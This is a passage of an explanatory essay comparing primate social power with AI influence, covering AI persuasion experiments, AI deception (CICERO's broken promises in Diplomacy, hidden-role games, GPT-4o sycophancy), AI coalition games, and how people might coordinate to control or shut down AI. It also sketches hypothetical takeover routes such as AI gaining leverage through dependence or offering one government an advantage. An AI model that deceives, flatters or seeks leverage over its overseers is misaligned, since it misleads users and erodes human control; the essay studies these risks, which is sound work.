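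People may not act in line with how much they say they trust AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites work by Landes and colleagues showing that people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. So people don't accept everything an AI recommends, but a convincing justification can still be false. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

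Serious harm from relying on AI seems rare per conversation but adds up across a large service. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed conversations on Claude.ai and found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Harm could occur in these conversations, but the rate of actual harm was lower. Software development made up about 40% of use and posed little risk of this kind.

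So far, an AI's position is weaker than that of the skilled vervets, because a chatbot normally answers whoever asks, and a user who dislikes the answer can try another system. An AI also does not automatically get anything in return for useful advice. It would have something closer to the vervets' veto if people could no longer do the work themselves and had no other system to use. That could happen gradually as people delegate more, without the AI demanding anything.

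### Changing minds in conversation

A chimpanzee can scream for help or hold out a hand, but it can't explain why others should take its side. An AI can give reasons, and researchers have run large trials of AI persuasion that compare people who had a persuasive conversation with people who did not.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with AI changed political opinions more than messages written by the same models did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

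Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several leading models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average change in their ratings relative to the change among people who had a neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
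|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them used a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching may have helped them a little, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

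The AI lost this lead and did about as well as the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of similar length and speed. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced its checkable factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and it predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

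Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from how much it said, rather than from a better understanding of the person it was talking to. In that respect, the advantage is more like physical size than social intelligence. But the slowed-down AI still matched some of the world's best debaters, and few people could produce 37 relevant claims in one conversation at any speed.

When 2,782 participants rated the issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation may therefore do little to help a cause in the long run. Repeated conversations could do more, but none of these experiments tested months of regular persuasion.

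AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament, which meant giving a name and email address on the petition's website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

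The tactics that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause, and the effect on opinion mainly among those who did not. An AI might therefore get more practical help by mobilising existing supporters than by converting opponents.

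Talking to an AI also increased charity donations in the short term. In the comparison with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

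Signing a petition or giving a few pence is a much smaller sacrifice than risking a job or breaking a rule on an AI's behalf. The participants were also paid to take part, and researchers chose the audience and the cause. Outside such experiments, an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and someone else usually controls the messaging services it would need. Telling people that a message comes from an AI may not protect them much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

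### Lies told by AI systems

Deception helped primates get bits of food, mate in secret and escape attack, usually when the target couldn't check what was true. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines AI deception as systematically creating false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. Like Whiten and Byrne's definition for primates, this one doesn't require the deceiver to intend to create a false belief.

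A well-known example of AI deception is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances while trying to conquer Europe. Meta had tried to train it to be largely honest. In one game, playing as France, CICERO planned with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. It finished first, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

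This comes closer to winning a high position by deception than any well-documented case in primates. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped CICERO win, though one game can't show how much of its success came from lies and how much from good military moves. Diplomacy also rewards betrayal, and because the game ends, betrayed players have less chance to grow wary of the betrayer, as Puist's companions at Arnhem grew wary of her.

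Researchers have since tested language models in games with hidden roles, such as Hoodwinked, in which a secret killer has to convince the survivors of its innocence. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), a 2023 Hoodwinked study found that stronger models deceived better mainly because they argued more persuasively, not because they made different moves. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites other studies in which models designed for reasoning were often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. If that is true outside games, relying on one AI to catch another's lies may be risky.

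Lying is part of these games, so the results show that a system can lie but not how often it would in ordinary work. A more familiar problem is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whether or not the users are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. Flattery is closer to grooming a superior than to raising a false alarm, and it can win approval without a plan to mislead.

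An AI's lies can also leave better evidence than a monkey's. A capuchin that has just fled from a false alarm has no record to check, but Park and colleagues found CICERO's broken promises by comparing its messages to different players. Anyone with the transcript could do the same, although England could not see what France was telling Germany during the game.

### AI systems as allies of each other

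Weak primates can defeat a stronger one if together they are strong enough and they trust each other to join the attack. AI systems could also cooperate. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, tested how well they win each other's support in a game modelled on the television contest Survivor. The game starts with seven AI players. In each of five rounds, they hold private conversations, make speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain, so a player has to survive each vote without making too many enemies among those it helps to remove.

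GPT-5.5 did best over 999 games with 49 models, winning 68 of its 152 games (45%). A player chosen at random would win one game in seven (14%). Murphy estimated that GPT-5.5 would beat the second-ranked model, GPT-5.2, in 64% of direct contests. The third-ranked model, GPT-5.3-Codex, would beat DeepSeek-R1-0528, an older model ranked 42nd, about 92% of the time.

Primatologists can't arrange a contest like this. Each player had one vote and nobody had stronger muscles or older relatives, so the large differences in success must come mostly from how the models played. This is much better evidence that social skill can decide who wins than anything yet available for baboons. But it shows this only in a game whose rules make talking and voting the only sources of power.

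Voters may also have favored models from their own company. When the two finalists came from different companies, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist if it came from their own company. The estimated preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Players had anonymous names, so voters may have preferred a style of argument similar to their own. This preference could also explain part of GPT-5.5's success, since several other players were OpenAI models.

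These games included no people, so they provide no evidence that AI systems would unite against people. Numbers alone would not give AI systems force either, because a thousand systems with a strength of zero have a combined strength of zero. They could gain leverage if people depended on their work and all of them stopped at once, as in a strike, but this is hypothetical at present.

AI agents can influence groups of people without being clever or working together. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few bots behaving randomly helped people in a network to coordinate. In other research, players who always cooperated kept cooperation going even among more selfish people. Han and colleagues also note that many AI agents may act in concert because one company owns them. From outside, that could look like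 an alliance between AI systems, although the company would be coordinating them.

### What makes an AI different from a low-ranking primate

Language gives an AI a large advantage over a weak chimpanzee. Yeroen could show which rival he supported, but he couldn't describe a plan to someone who had never met either of them. An AI can make a detailed offer, answer objections and explain what to do next. It can also give people who don't know each other a common plan, as a human organiser does.

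An AI's ability to run many copies of itself may be an even bigger advantage. The canvassers in the persuasion experiments had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day matches the career total of 10,000 such canvassers in one day. An AI with many possible backers could also survive the loss of one, unlike Foudouko, who became an outcast after his main partner was injured.

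Some people who worry about an AI takeover imagine a system that helps many ambitious people at once, then concentrates on those who gain power. Others expect society to resist, as it has often resisted human propaganda and fraud once people recognised them. Nobody has tested either prediction. The trials measured conversations about fixed topics over minutes or weeks, which is very different from finding allies and keeping them for years.

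Copying also has a drawback for the AI, because its copies share the same weaknesses. If a company discovers that one copy lies to customers, it has reason to distrust them all. The company can also change every copy it runs with a single update, whereas a chimpanzee's rivals can hurt him or drive him away but can't alter his preferences overnight.

An AI also needs hardware that belongs to someone else. A deposed chimpanzee can live alone on the edge of the group and come back months later, as Ntologi did at Mahale. GPT-4o could not keep itself running in ChatGPT, or return there on its own, once OpenAI stopped offering it there. An AI would be less dependent if it controlled its own computers or if many owners kept copies running, but then it would no longer lack resources.

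Companies can keep records of what their systems write and look for patterns across many conversations, as the Claude.ai analysis did. No chimpanzee could have reviewed everything Yeroen did with Luit and Nikkie. But records help only if someone examines them, and a small team could not read 76,000 worrying conversations a day. Even a complete record leaves out what users later do because of the AI's advice.

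### What would a united human response need?

The weakest of the three chimpanzees can decide a contest only while the other two oppose each other. Yeroen lost this leverage when Luit and Nikkie each stopped taking his side against the other. An AI that depends on rivalry between people would likewise lose its leverage if the rivals agreed to do without the AI.

A company that controls a system can act without a coalition. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on its own, despite thousands of protests. Agreement becomes important when several companies or countries run similar systems, because each may worry that stopping first would help the others. In the two-firm example, the stronger firm keeps a 57% chance of winning if both stop, but has only a 44% chance if the other secretly continues. Each side would therefore need a way to check that the other had stopped.

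Americans agree more on keeping AI under human control than on who should do it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans give similar answers, and majorities of both think AI is developing too quickly. But AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well.

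People with more power are more divided. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he fears China would gain an advantage. The two firms face the same problem, and broad public support can't solve it unless the governments and companies involved expect their rivals to keep an agreement too.

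People would also have to act before they became too dependent on the AI, since a business that can't operate without an AI risks a great deal by switching it off. Keeping human skills and alternative systems available would reduce that risk. It would also help to agree in advance what evidence should lead to a shutdown and who has the authority to order it, because people could otherwise spend the critical days arguing about both.

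An agreement might still break down if one member received a better offer, as can happen among the three chimpanzees. In theory, an AI could make such an offer by promising one company or government an advantage over the rest, or its owner could do so unprompted. Members would have less reason to accept if they expected the others to find out and respond together.
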